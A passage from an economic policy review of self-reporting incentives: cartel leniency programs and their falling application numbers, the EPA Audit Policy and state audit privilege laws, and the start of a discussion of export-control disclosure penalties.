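The European and Spanish data are more reassuring about fines, because the total for a whole cartel rose even after subtracting the discounts for confessing. Those discounts could otherwise have made collusion cheaper overall. In the European Union, the average total (in 2010 prices) was €74 million in cases without leniency and €265 million in cases with it. Confessions may have given the Commission the evidence to justify larger fines. Borrell and colleagues mention another possibility, that authorities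 raised fines to make up for the discounts. Because the leniency programs came with heavier penalties, studies can't easily separate the effects of the two.

### Why the American and European results differ

Brenner (2009), in *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program*, was much less positive about Europe's first program than Miller was about the American one. Brenner studied 61 cartels that the Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Under the 1996 program, investigations were about a year and a half shorter and fines were higher, which suggests that the Commission had better evidence. But Hinloopen and colleagues report that Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected or in how long those cartels had lasted. They take this as a sign that the program deterred few cartels.

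Zhou argues that Brenner's method hid the effect of leniency. If leniency first lengthens discovered cartels and then shortens them, averaging the two periods may show no effect. When Zhou combined the periods as Brenner had, the estimated effect was statistically insignificant. It became large and significant only when Zhou restricted the sample to cartels formed before July 1996. Brenner had tried to isolate the short run by looking at the program's first three years, but Zhou considers that cutoff arbitrary. Zhou's explanation is only as reliable as Zhou's own estimates, which depend on the problematic sorting.

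The programs' design is a simpler explanation. The American program had offered automatic immunity since 1993, while the European one left applicants unsure whether they would get immunity until 2002, near the end of Brenner's data. Hoang and colleagues examined cases the Commission decided between 2000 and 2011 and found that the 2002 reform increased the number of firms reporting themselves.

Stephan's *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* examines who confessed under the 1996 program. Most of the immunity and discounts went to members of cartels that were failing or had already failed. Most leniency cases came after, or at about the same time as, an equivalent investigation by the US Department of Justice. In the cases that involved only the European Union, all but one of the cartels had failed before anyone reported them. Nearly half of the leniency cases concerned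 closely related infringements in the chemicals industry.

A firm in this position gives up little by confessing, because its cartel no longer earns anything and V, the value of continuing undetected, is close to zero. An American investigation has also made discovery in Europe more likely. The early European program seems to have helped the Commission prosecute such cartels faster but done little to break up profitable ones. The gain in speed may not have lasted. Borrell and colleagues found weak evidence that investigations became longer under leniency, perhaps because there was more material to examine. But the European and Spanish figures were already following different trends before the programs began, so the comparison is unreliable.

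Other researchers have looked at whole markets instead of discovered cartels. Borrell and colleagues report that Klein compared industries across OECD countries and found that leniency programs made competition more intense. This approach also captures the effects of hidden cartels, although competition can increase for reasons unrelated to cartels. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, Heim and colleagues found that firms bought more minority stakes in other domestic firms after their countries adopted effective leniency programs. Owning part of a competitor gives a firm less reason to betray it, so some firms may have bought these stakes to restore trust that leniency had damaged.

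### Cartels in the laboratory

Economists can observe every cartel in a market they create themselves. In a typical experiment, students play the managers of competing firms and earn real money according to their profits. They can agree to fix prices, but they risk a fine if they do. The experimenters randomly assign groups to play with or without leniency, then compare how many cartels form, how long they last and what prices they charge.

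Most of these experiments support leniency. Hinloopen and colleagues conclude from about 15 years of such experiments that leniency generally reduces cartel formation, increases discovery and lowers prices, compared with fines and inspections alone.

In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni and colleagues tested whether leniency needs the threat of an outside investigation to deter cartels. The authority had a 2% chance of discovering an unreported cartel in some markets and no chance in others. Leniency deterred cartels in both. With leniency, high fines were effective even when firms could be caught only if a partner confessed.

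The two-firm example from the previous section shows how this can happen. With a fine of 100 and no outside detection, a firm does better to stay silent unless it thinks its partner is at least 44% likely to report. Doubling the fine to 200 lowers that threshold to 29%. Without leniency, neither fine would matter, because no firm would report itself and nobody else could discover the cartel.

An experiment by Chowdhury and Wandschneider also suggests that fines matter. Leniency was more effective with a high fine and a low chance of detection than with a low fine and a high chance of detection. Evidence from real cartels gives this some support. Jiménez, Ojeda-Cabral and Ordóñez-de-Haro studied 132 cartels that the European Commission penalized between 1996 and 2020, and found that firms were more likely to report when they expected higher fines, except for ringleaders, who were less likely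 to.

In many experiments the students could exchange only a few prepared messages, a disadvantage that real executives don't have. Two sets of experiments found that leniency is less effective when participants can talk freely, and executives who have known each other for years may have even more ways to build trust. Hinloopen and Onderstal found leniency ineffective in standard auctions, which is discouraging because bid rigging is one of cartel prosecutors' main targets.

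In another experiment, Clemens and Rau found that more firms chose to become ringleaders when the rules excluded ringleaders from leniency, as the American policy does. A likely reason is that firms without access to immunity have less to gain from betraying their partners, which makes them safer to collude with.

Leniency may also lead the cartels that still form to charge more. Borrell and colleagues report that in three sets of experiments, cartels charged higher prices when there was a leniency program. Customers as a whole can still benefit. Suppose there are ten markets where the competitive price is 100, and without leniency six of them have cartels charging 120. The average price is 112. If leniency leaves only three cartels but they charge 130, the average falls to 109, though customers in those three markets pay more than before. It isn't clear whether this happens in real markets.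 Borrell and colleagues say they cannot tell whether leniency has stabilized undiscovered hard-core cartels.

### The fall in applications after 2015

Firms began to use leniency less around the time that most countries had adopted it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, collects figures from competition authorities around the world. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) reported that applications fell by 58% in OECD jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, and by 65% across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. The decline started well before the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the jurisdictions that received any applications and reported throughout the period, 82% received fewer in 2021 than in 2015.

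The OECD's ten-year review, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*, extends the series to 2024. It gives the change from each year to the next, from which one can calculate an approximate level:

| Year | Change from previous year | Approximate level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 100 |
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
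| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Applications had recovered from much of their decline by 2023, but in 2024 they were still more than a third below their 2015 level. These figures exclude the United States, where *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (2019) described "a serious downturn in leniency applicants and criminal enforcement".

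The application totals are a rough measure of how many cartels firms have revealed. They include later applicants as well as the first, so a cartel with five members can produce five applications, and an international cartel can produce several in each country. A few authorities also receive most of the applications. Between 2015 and 2021, six OECD jurisdictions received more than 100 each, while 70% received fewer than 50.

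The optimistic explanation is that leniency worked and there are fewer cartels left to report. The OECD points out that some of the largest fines in the history of competition enforcement, including those for a cartel of European truck makers, came between 2016 and 2018 and may have frightened other firms. Applications also seem to vary with a program's age. Lapenta found that they tended to be few at first, increase between 12 and 24 years after a program began, and then decline. But Lapenta doubts that cartels have become much rarer. Some European and American studies, though they rest on strong assumptions, suggest that a high and fairly stable proportion of cartels has gone undetected for decades.

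### Damages claims

A firm that confesses to a cartel gives its customers a reason to sue. In 2014 the European Union adopted a directive that made it easier for cartel victims to claim compensation, and many people have blamed it for the decline in applications. It does increase L, the cost of exposure beyond the fine. To limit the harm, the directive bars the use of leniency statements in damages cases in national courts, but victims can still rely on the Commission's finding that there was a cartel.

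The European directive on damages claims probably doesn't fully explain the fall in leniency applications. Between 2015 and 2021, applications fell by 60% in Europe, 65% in the Asia-Pacific region and 66% in Latin America and the Caribbean. If the directive were the main cause, Europe should have had a much steeper fall than other regions. Damages claims may have become more common outside Europe too, but the directive didn't cause that.

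Damages claims could reduce confessions without increasing the number of cartels, because compensation is an additional penalty that makes collusion less attractive. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, allowing damages claims reduced the number of cartels that formed but made the existing ones more stable. The stabilizing effect disappeared when the firm that reported the cartel did not have to pay damages. In a theoretical model, Buccirossi and colleagues similarly found that damages claims make leniency more effective if the authority shares its evidence with the victims and the law minimizes the whistleblower's own liability. These findings support the American approach of limiting what the leniency recipient owes while keeping the other members fully liable.

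### Authorities that wait for confessions

An authority with a successful leniency program may be tempted to stop looking for cartels itself, because confessions come with evidence and cost less to pursue. Lapenta cites a review by Ysewyn and Kahmann of the European Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations had started with an immunity applicant. Other authorities relied less on leniency. In Spain, 36 of the 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications, and another eight came from information officials found while following up on those applications.

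Firms that notice the lack of independent investigations have less reason to confess. In the two-firm example, if the chance of outside detection falls from 10% to 2%, silence is the better choice until a firm thinks its partner is 43% likely to report, up from 37.5%. The change is modest because each firm still fears that the other will report. A cartel whose members trust one another has much less to fear. Harrington and Chang found in a later model that leniency can backfire if fines are low and it draws resources away from other cases.

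Successful deterrence could also explain part of the fall in independent investigations, but it is hard to accept as the full explanation. An authority that has deterred many cartels will find fewer by any method, so the cases it starts itself and those that begin with a confession should decline together. Yet in European cases where some firm received leniency, the share that the Commission had started on its own initiative fell from 33% under the 1996 program to 6% under the 2006 version, while the share that began with a confession nearly doubled.

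It is less clear that this reliance on confessions caused the later fall in applications. The OECD's figures on surprise inspections, which also exclude the United States, offer a partial test. Authorities carried out about 17% more inspections in 2019 than in 2015, yet applications fell by a third. Both fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors at home. Inspections rebounded in 2021 and then declined for three years, while applications kept rising until 2023. If firms were responding mainly to inspections, one would expect applications to track them more closely. But many inspections follow a confession, so their number is a poor measure of how hard authorities search for unreported cartels. A better test would use only inspections that authorities began on their own.

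### Applying in many countries

By 2024, 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's data had a leniency program. Immunity in one gives no protection in the others, so a member of an international cartel has to consider every country where the cartel operated. Even within the European Union, the Commission's program binds only the Commission, and national authorities run their own.

The more countries are involved, the harder it is for a firm to be the first to confess in all of them. If a firm has a 90% chance of being first in each of ten countries, and those chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of being first in all ten. A firm that confesses in nine countries and comes second in the tenth may have given that country the evidence for a heavy fine. In practice, the firm that is first in one country is often first in others too, so the odds should be better than 35%, but the firm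 still has to pay the legal costs of preparing ten applications.

This burden could help explain why the totals fell so far, since one global cartel that keeps quiet may remove dozens of applications from the count. It explains the timing less well, because most of the burden already existed when applications peaked. Only ten of the jurisdictions in the OECD's data introduced leniency programs during the decade. The burden also has little bearing on purely national cartels, whose members need to apply only once. Lapenta thinks that none of the proposed explanations is sufficient alone and that their importance varies by country.

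For international cartels, one possible remedy is a shared marker, which would hold a firm's place in the queue in several countries at once. Lapenta uses the Patent Cooperation Treaty as a model, which lets an inventor file one international application and decide later where to pursue a patent. Each country still decides whether to grant it.

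## Do environmental audit policies and privileges bring violations to light?

A company that breaks a pollution rule usually has no accomplice. An employee might report it, but no other company is competing with it for immunity, so the distrust that makes antitrust leniency effective is mostly missing. Unlike cartel members, who know they have fixed prices, the company may not know about its violation, because a leaking valve can go unnoticed for years. An environmental agency that wants companies to report their own violations therefore has to get them to look for those violations first.

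An environmental audit is a systematic internal check of whether a company is obeying environmental law. Audits can be expensive. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas plants where gases might escape. This produced between four and seven million data points, which the company then had to organize and analyze.

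### Why a company might not look

Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that a company that audits itself creates evidence against itself. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain the auditors' files, employees may have to testify about what they found, and an unhappy employee may send documents to the authorities. In several well-publicized cases, companies discovered that a practice they had thought harmless was causing illegal emissions, and reported it to regulators. The regulators imposed significant fines for violations they might never have detected otherwise.

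Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that it is breaking a rule, and the fine is 100. If it doesn't audit, the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering any violation, so the company expects to pay 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. An audit costs 2 and, if it finds a violation, leaves records that raise the chance of discovery to 30%. If the company audits and keeps quiet, it expects to pay 2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 17, not counting the cost of correcting the violation.

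Once this company had found a violation, a reduced penalty of 20 would get it to confess, because staying silent would cost it 30. But the same offer would not get it to audit in the first place, because auditing and confessing would cost 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, while staying ignorant costs only 5. An audit would be worthwhile only if the reduced penalty were 6 or less.

In general, let v be the chance that there is a violation to find and A the cost of the audit. With F as the full penalty, s as the reduced one and p as the detection probability without an audit, the company will look and confess if

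s ≤ pF − A/v.

Without the last term, this is Kaplow and Shavell's condition for a violator that already knows about its violation. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) models the decision to audit in much the same way. The last term is largest for companies that are probably innocent. If v is 10% instead of 50%, the limit in the example falls from 6 to −10, so even immunity won't make the company audit. Audits can have other benefits, such as preventing accidents, and these reduce A.

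Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest another remedy, which doesn't require a confession. The agency would reduce the fine whenever a company's own audit had helped the agency detect the violation. In the example, a fine of about 33 instead of 100 would cancel out the higher chance of discovery, so auditing would cost the company only the 2 it spends on the audit. The company could correct the problem and tell nobody, which Pfaff and Sanchirico think might well count as a regulatory success. That is reasonable for a leak that the company has stopped, but less satisfactory if other people need to know about the violation, for example to protect themselves from what has already escaped.

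### The federal Audit Policy

In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a policy called "Incentives for Self-Policing", better known as the Audit Policy. It divides a fine into two parts. One recovers the economic benefit of the violation, such as the money a company saved by not treating its waste. The other, the gravity-based penalty, depends on how serious the violation was. If a company meets all nine of EPA's conditions, the agency cancels the gravity-based penalty but can still collect the economic benefit.

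One condition is that the company found the violation systematically, through an audit or a compliance management system. A company that meets only the other eight conditions gets 75% off the gravity-based penalty. Those eight include finding the violation voluntarily, which rules out anything found through legally required monitoring. The company must also disclose the violation in writing within 21 days, and before a regulator would probably have found it. In most cases it must correct the violation within 60 days of discovering it. It must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA.

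The remaining two conditions exclude certain violations. A company gets no reduction if the violation caused serious actual harm, may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of an order or consent agreement. It also gets no reduction if it repeats the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within three years, or has a pattern of violations across its facilities within five years.

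The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent of the facility has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that there may be a violation. A company can miss the deadline because a technician who suspected a violation didn't tell the managers. The limit was originally 10 days (Stafford 2007, *Should You Turn Yourself In?*), and the revision that extended it took effect on May 11, 2000 (FindLaw, *Environmental Law News Bulletin*).

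EPA also says it will not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the conditions, even if they didn't find the violation systematically, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports to start investigations. But the Audit Policy is only a guideline for government staff, and Pfaff and Sanchirico report that critics complain it contains no promise a company could enforce. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, found penalty information for 70% of the disclosures made between 2001 and 2005, and in 97% of those EPA had nonetheless waived the whole penalty.

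By 2015 the large number of disclosed violations had, in EPA's words, "taxed the Agency's ability" to resolve them promptly. That December EPA launched a website, eDisclosure, through which companies must now submit almost all civil disclosures. The nine conditions stayed the same. A company can disclose a potential violation and investigate afterwards, much as a cartel member can with a marker. It then has 60 days to certify that it has identified and corrected the violation. The correction is still due within 60 days of discovery, so a company that takes all 21 days to disclose has only 39 left to fix the problem.

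EPA sorts these disclosures into two categories. The first covers most violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires companies to inform the authorities about hazardous chemicals. If the company meets every condition, the system automatically issues a notice that the matter is closed without a penalty, and EPA makes spot checks. The second category covers EPCRA violations that involve a failure to report a chemical release or that brought a significant economic benefit, along with violations of all other laws. In these cases the company receives only an acknowledgment, and EPA decides whether it qualifies for a reduced penalty only if the agency considers enforcement. The company therefore confesses without knowing what it will pay, which was also the weakness of the first American antitrust leniency program.

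Self-reporting may also attract publicity. Crowell & Moring reported that EPA expected to release a disclosure relatively soon after receiving it, and before resolving it, if someone filed a freedom-of-information request. The agency would decide case by case whether a release would harm a protected interest.

A company that has just bought a facility probably has less reputation to lose by admitting the previous owner's violations. EPA has separate terms for new owners who want a "clean start", and it doesn't count violations from before the purchase as repeats.

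### The part of the fine that remains

EPA charges companies for the economic benefit of violations they disclose, which keeps them from breaking rules on purpose and then confessing. In Stafford's example, a facility that neglects to sample its waste for several months and then discloses this owes whatever it saved on the sampling, so it has gained nothing.

The charge also affects which violations are worth disclosing. Pfaff and Sanchirico let x be the gravity-based share of a fine F. A company that qualifies for the full reduction pays F(1 − x) if it confesses and pF on average if it stays silent. It therefore confesses if

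x > 1 − p.

If the chance of detection is 20%, confessing saves a company money on average only if the gravity-based penalty makes up more than 80% of the fine, whatever the fine's size. The terms are harsher for a company that found its violation by accident, because it still pays a quarter of the gravity-based penalty. Even with no economic benefit to repay, such a company saves money on average by confessing only if the chance of detection is above 25%.

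Paperwork violations easily pass this test. A company that fails to file a form saves little more than clerical and legal costs, while one that fails to replace its pollution controls may save far more. In 1998 EPA publicized the telephone company GTE's disclosure of 600 violations at 314 facilities, most of them failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. GTE's economic benefit from the violations was $52,264. The gravity-based penalty, which EPA waived, was $2.38 million, or 98% of the combined amount. On those figures, confessing was cheaper for GTE if it thought the chance of detection was above about 2%.

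Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in only seven other cases. The benefit was 2% of the fine or less in five of them, and about one-third and two-thirds in the other two. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the explanation.

### The dispute over state privilege and immunity laws

Many states thought the federal offer too small and passed their own privilege and immunity laws. An audit privilege keeps others from using the results of a company's internal audit as evidence against it. An immunity law releases the company from state penalties for violations it finds, reports and corrects. Oregon adopted a privilege in 1993. According to a list cited by Pfaff and Sanchirico, by August 2001 five states had only a privilege, Rhode Island had only immunity, and another 20 were listed under a joint heading of privilege and immunity.

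Supporters of privilege want companies to audit more. In the example above, audit records raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%. If a privilege brings it back to 10%, the company again expects to pay 5 in fines, and the audit costs it only 2. Companies that audit are likely to correct some of the violations they find. In a model by Friesen that Stafford describes, companies audit only if they intend to correct what they find, although some never disclose the violation.

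EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" policies. A privilege can hide evidence from prosecutors, and potentially from people injured by the pollution. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Dana's argument that immunity would weaken companies' incentives to prevent and fix violations. States enforce much of federal environmental law on EPA's behalf, and EPA threatened to take that authority away from states whose laws it considered too broad. As a compromise, Orts and Murray proposed giving companies a privilege only if they took part in a disclosure system supervised by EPA.

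A privilege could either increase or reduce disclosure, whatever its effect on auditing. It could reduce disclosure because it makes staying silent safer: in the example, a company that has found a violation will pay up to 30 to settle the matter if its audit records are open to others, but only up to 10 if they are secret. However, Stafford points out that disclosing a violation reveals the existence of audit records, which a court might then demand, so a privilege that protects those records also makes it safer to disclose.

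The evidence suggests that privilege does little to increase disclosure and that immunity may do more. Short and Toffel, in *Turning Themselves In*, found some evidence that state immunity laws led companies to disclose more under the federal policy, but none that privilege did. Stafford found the same among about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste. An immunity law raised a typical facility's chance of disclosing a violation in 2001 from about 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. When Stafford looked only at facilities that generated large quantities of waste, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

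This doesn't settle the dispute, because supporters of privilege mainly predict that it will lead to more auditing. Companies don't have to tell EPA that they audit themselves, so nobody has complete data on how many do.

### How much companies have disclosed

Organizations have regularly disclosed violations under the Audit Policy. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Goldberg Segalla gives EPA's total for 1995 to 2020 as roughly 28,000 facilities, or about 1,100 a year. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that disclosures had risen by 75% since the launch of eDisclosure, to about 545 a year. The longer-term increase looks modest, because the 2001 figures that Stafford obtained from EPA already contained 431 disclosures. One disclosure can cover many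 facilities, and those 431 covered at least 1,158.

Some companies had already reported violations to regulators before 1995, so not all of these reports are due to the policy. The reports are also few compared with the number of regulated facilities. In 2005, about 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation, while EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000 and regulated about 1.1 million.

Stafford's hazardous waste data give a rough idea of how many violations remain hidden. In 2001 inspectors visited about 3% of the facilities and found violations at around a third of those. Inspectors choose their targets, so the violation rate was probably lower among the other 97%. But even if it was only a tenth as high, about 20,000 of those facilities would have been violators. Only 325 facilities disclosed anything that year, and some of those disclosures concerned other environmental laws.

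### Mostly paperwork

Pfaff and Sanchirico tested whether the disclosed violations were serious. They compared about 3,400 violations, from the 137 cases in EPA's Audit Policy files for 1994 to 1999, with more than 20,000 violations that EPA had pursued through ordinary enforcement.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | EPA's administrative cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or notify | 92% | 18% | 4% |
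| Violations of EPCRA | 72% | 11% | 2% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 7% | 26% | 14% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

A reporting failure can be serious, for instance if firefighters don't know that a warehouse contains toxic chemicals, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines. Disclosed violations drew lower fines on average, both overall and under almost every law. About half of the ordinary cases had no recorded fine, but treating the missing fines as zero would not have reversed the result. A few huge cases like GTE's also don't explain the high share of reporting violations among disclosures. When they counted only the first violation in each case, more than 70% of the disclosures still concerned reporting.

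The structure of the fine is one explanation, and private lawsuits are another. Many environmental laws let citizens sue violators, and Pfaff and Sanchirico think a company that discloses illegal emissions is more exposed to such suits than one that discloses and corrects a missing report. Emissions violations may also cost more to find.

The policy's conditions probably explain part of the pattern too. They exclude violations that caused serious harm and those that a company finds through legally required monitoring. The Clean Water Act requires companies to measure and report their discharges, so many illegal discharges could not have qualified for the Audit Policy. The comparison accurately describes the violations disclosed under the policy, but it overstates companies' reluctance to confess to serious ones.

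Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some companies might disclose small violations to distract EPA from large ones. They found no direct evidence of this, and their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive.

Disclosures may have changed since the 1990s. Stafford noted a shift in the laws involved but could not repeat the analysis, because EPA's later database lacked the necessary detail. The 2018 figures suggest the change was limited, since more than half of disclosures still concerned EPCRA.

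### Do inspections make companies confess?

Short and Toffel found, as the basic model predicts, that facilities were more likely to disclose if EPA or a state had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had targeted them for closer scrutiny. In Stafford's hazardous waste data, facilities with more inspections over the previous five years also disclosed more often, and those that inspectors had not inspected disclosed less.

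Stretesky's *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* reached the opposite conclusion, that more inspections would do little to increase self-policing. It compared 551 companies that had used the Audit Policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 whose violations EPA had discovered. The disclosers had been inspected more often in the previous two years, an average of 0.89 times per facility against 0.37, but they were also larger and had mostly broken different laws. After adjusting for such differences, Stretesky found that an additional inspection raised the odds of being a discloser by only 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Enforcement actions had no significant effect either.

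The comparison group makes that conclusion doubtful. Imagine that inspectors rarely visit one group of 1,000 violators, of which 10 confess and EPA catches 20. They often visit a second group of 1,000, of which 30 confess and EPA catches 60. Frequent inspections have tripled the number of confessions, but a researcher who compares only confessed violators with caught ones will find one confession for every two catches in both groups, and no sign of an effect. Stretesky's result therefore indicates that inspections did not change the share of discovered violations that were confessed, and leaves open whether inspections brought more violations to light.

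This may not be the whole explanation. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, report that Stretesky and Gabriel used the same kind of comparison group for Clean Air Act violations alone and found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. The mix of laws could explain why the results differ. In Stretesky's larger sample, 58% of the disclosers had broken EPCRA, compared with 8% of the companies EPA had caught, and Stretesky suggests that regulators did not pursue EPCRA violations aggressively. Air inspections would have had less influence on EPCRA disclosures.

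Larger companies disclosed more in both Stretesky's study and Short and Toffel's. Large companies can afford staff who follow changes in the law. Stretesky found that smaller companies responded more than large ones when EPA sent letters about the Audit Policy to their industry, so some smaller companies may not have heard of the policy before then.

The link with inspections matters for the policy's prospects because EPA has recently encouraged disclosure while cutting back on enforcement. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, described a preference for voluntary disclosure and help with compliance over an adversarial approach. Geis and Patel (2026), in *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy*, explain that EPA's enforcement office adopted a "compliance first" policy in December 2025 that relies less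 on formal enforcement. By September 2026, Aldhous (2026), in *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, was reporting that the agency had retreated from its role in protecting clean air and water.

The Audit Policy remains in force, but its discount is worth less if companies no longer expect EPA to catch them. If the chance of detection falls from 20% to 5%, the gravity-based penalty must make up more than 95% of the fine, rather than 80%, for self-reporting to save a company money on average. The violations still worth reporting would be even more likely to be failures to file forms.

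### Fewer inspections after a confession

Companies might also disclose violations in the hope that inspectors will scrutinize them less. EPA has never promised this, and its staff have disagreed about what a disclosure means. For *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) spoke to one inspector who would be less suspicious of a company that had disclosed a violation and another who would be more suspicious. A former EPA attorney told them that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag".

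On average, facilities that disclosed violations did get fewer inspections. Toffel and Short matched 688 of them with more than 19,000 that had not disclosed any. The matched facilities were in the same industries and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act in the previous two years. In the following years, inspections fell by 17% at the disclosing facilities relative to the others. The reduction was 23% for facilities with clean records, while those with recent violations saw no significant change.

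Stafford estimated a far larger effect for hazardous waste. A disclosure in 2001 cut the chance of an inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average, and facilities with poor records benefited most. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from 15% to almost zero. The two studies cover different laws and periods, but Toffel and Short's smaller figure is easier to believe because Stafford's estimate depends on the questionable assumption that state immunity laws affect inspections only by encouraging disclosure. Stafford found no direct link between the laws and inspections in the 2001 data, but Stafford's earlier study, which covered ten years, had found more inspections in states with immunity laws.

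Fewer inspections are a sensible reward if disclosers are more law-abiding, and they free inspectors to visit other facilities. They can also encourage cheating. In Stafford's later model, the agency inspects one group of facilities often and another group rarely, and a facility can move to the second group by disclosing an accidental violation. Suppose obeying a pollution limit costs 20 a year, the fine for deliberately ignoring it is 100, and the yearly chance of inspection is 30% in the first group and 5% in the second. A facility in the first group obeys, because ignoring the limit would bring an average fine of 30 a year. If it discloses a small spill and moves to the second group, the average fine falls to 5 a year, so it saves money by ignoring the limit until an inspector catches it and sends it back. With other costs and inspection rates, disclosure and deliberate compliance increase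 together in Stafford's model.

### Has the environment improved?

Toffel and Short found some evidence that companies keep auditing themselves after they disclose violations. Companies that do so should have fewer "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals, which come from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than the matched facilities. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7 across the sample. The reduction was 23% at facilities with clean records, but only 7% at those with recent violations, which was not statistically significant.

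These figures are more informative than the number of violations that inspectors found. Toffel and Short reported in 2007 that facilities' compliance records improved after disclosure, but a record can look cleaner just because there were fewer inspections. Companies, however, have to report one-time releases whether or not an inspector visits. Even so, the reduction may not be due to the Audit Policy. A new environmental manager might both disclose old violations and maintain the tanks better, and matching on past inspections cannot rule that out. The difference between facilities with good and poor records was also only borderline significant, so it is too early to conclude that self-policing never helps facilities with poor records.

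The Audit Policy could also affect how often companies break the rules, including companies that never disclose anything. Stafford's 2005 study followed about 9,500 large generators and managers of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001 and found no significant overall change in violations after the policy began. Violations rose in one of EPA's ten regions and fell in another. This evidence is weak because the federal policy began everywhere at once, which left no unaffected facilities for comparison. Still, it doesn't support the fear that leniency would lead companies to break more rules, or the hope that it would lead them to break fewer.

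The state laws give a better test because states adopted them at different times and some never did. Stafford estimated that, with the federal policy in place, a typical facility had an 18% chance of violating the rules in a given year. A state audit privilege reduced this to 15%. Adding immunity raised it to 16%, and adding a state policy that rewarded disclosure without requiring an audit lowered it to 12%. Stafford suggests that privilege encourages facilities to audit themselves and fix problems before they become violations.

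That would mean the states were right, but the same figures could also support EPA's position, because Stafford could count only the violations that inspectors detected. The statistical model adjusts for how often inspectors visit but not for how much they can find, and violations may be harder to detect at a facility that can keep its audit records secret. Measurements of pollution outside the plants would help separate the two explanations, because they don't depend on access to a facility's records.

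## How do export control and sanctions agencies reward disclosure, and does it work?

Illegal exports are harder to find than pollution, which inspectors can measure outside a plant without the company's help. The exported product ends up in another country, often with a customer who wants to hide it. Agencies that enforce export controls therefore depend on companies to report their own violations.

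Export controls restrict the goods, software and technology that companies may send to certain countries and customers, often by requiring a license. Sanctions restrict business with particular countries, organizations and people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of commercial products with possible military uses, such as advanced computer chips. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions, and the State Department controls weapons exports. All three agencies can impose civil penalties. The Justice Department prosecutes willful violations as crimes.

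As with pollution, companies often break these rules without knowing it. BIS's Entity List names foreign organizations that companies need a license to supply with controlled products. Its foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to some products made abroad with American technology or equipment. Compliance staff at the German company Bosch wrongly concluded that the rule covered only physical goods, not software, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

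### Half off the base penalty

BIS and OFAC both calculate a fine from a base penalty, a starting amount that they then raise or lower for aggravating and mitigating factors. Disclosure lowers the starting amount itself. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) sets these limits:

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to half the legal maximum |
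| BIS learned of it some other way | Up to the full value | Up to the legal maximum |

A case is egregious if the violation was particularly serious, for example because the company acted willfully or harmed national security. The legal maximum in 2024 was $364,992 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $10 million shipment, disclosure halves the highest base penalty, from $10 million to $5 million in an ordinary case and from $20 million to $10 million in an egregious one.

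Before September 2024, BIS capped the base penalty in ordinary cases at $125,000 if the company disclosed the violation and $250,000 if it didn't. A company that disclosed an illegal $100 million sale could face a base penalty of at most $125,000, but can now face one of $50 million. BIS removed the caps because it thought they were too low to deter large violations, but the change also made disclosing a large violation far more expensive.

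A 50% discount is not very attractive on its own, because in Kaplow and Shavell's model it is worth accepting only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. However, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that BIS has closed nearly all disclosures with a warning letter or no action rather than a fine. If a company that discloses has a 10% chance of being fined half the full amount, its expected fine is 5% of the full amount, so disclosing is better for it if the chance of detection is above 5%. With a 50% discount, disclosing is better whenever the chance of a fine after disclosure is less than twice the chance of detection.

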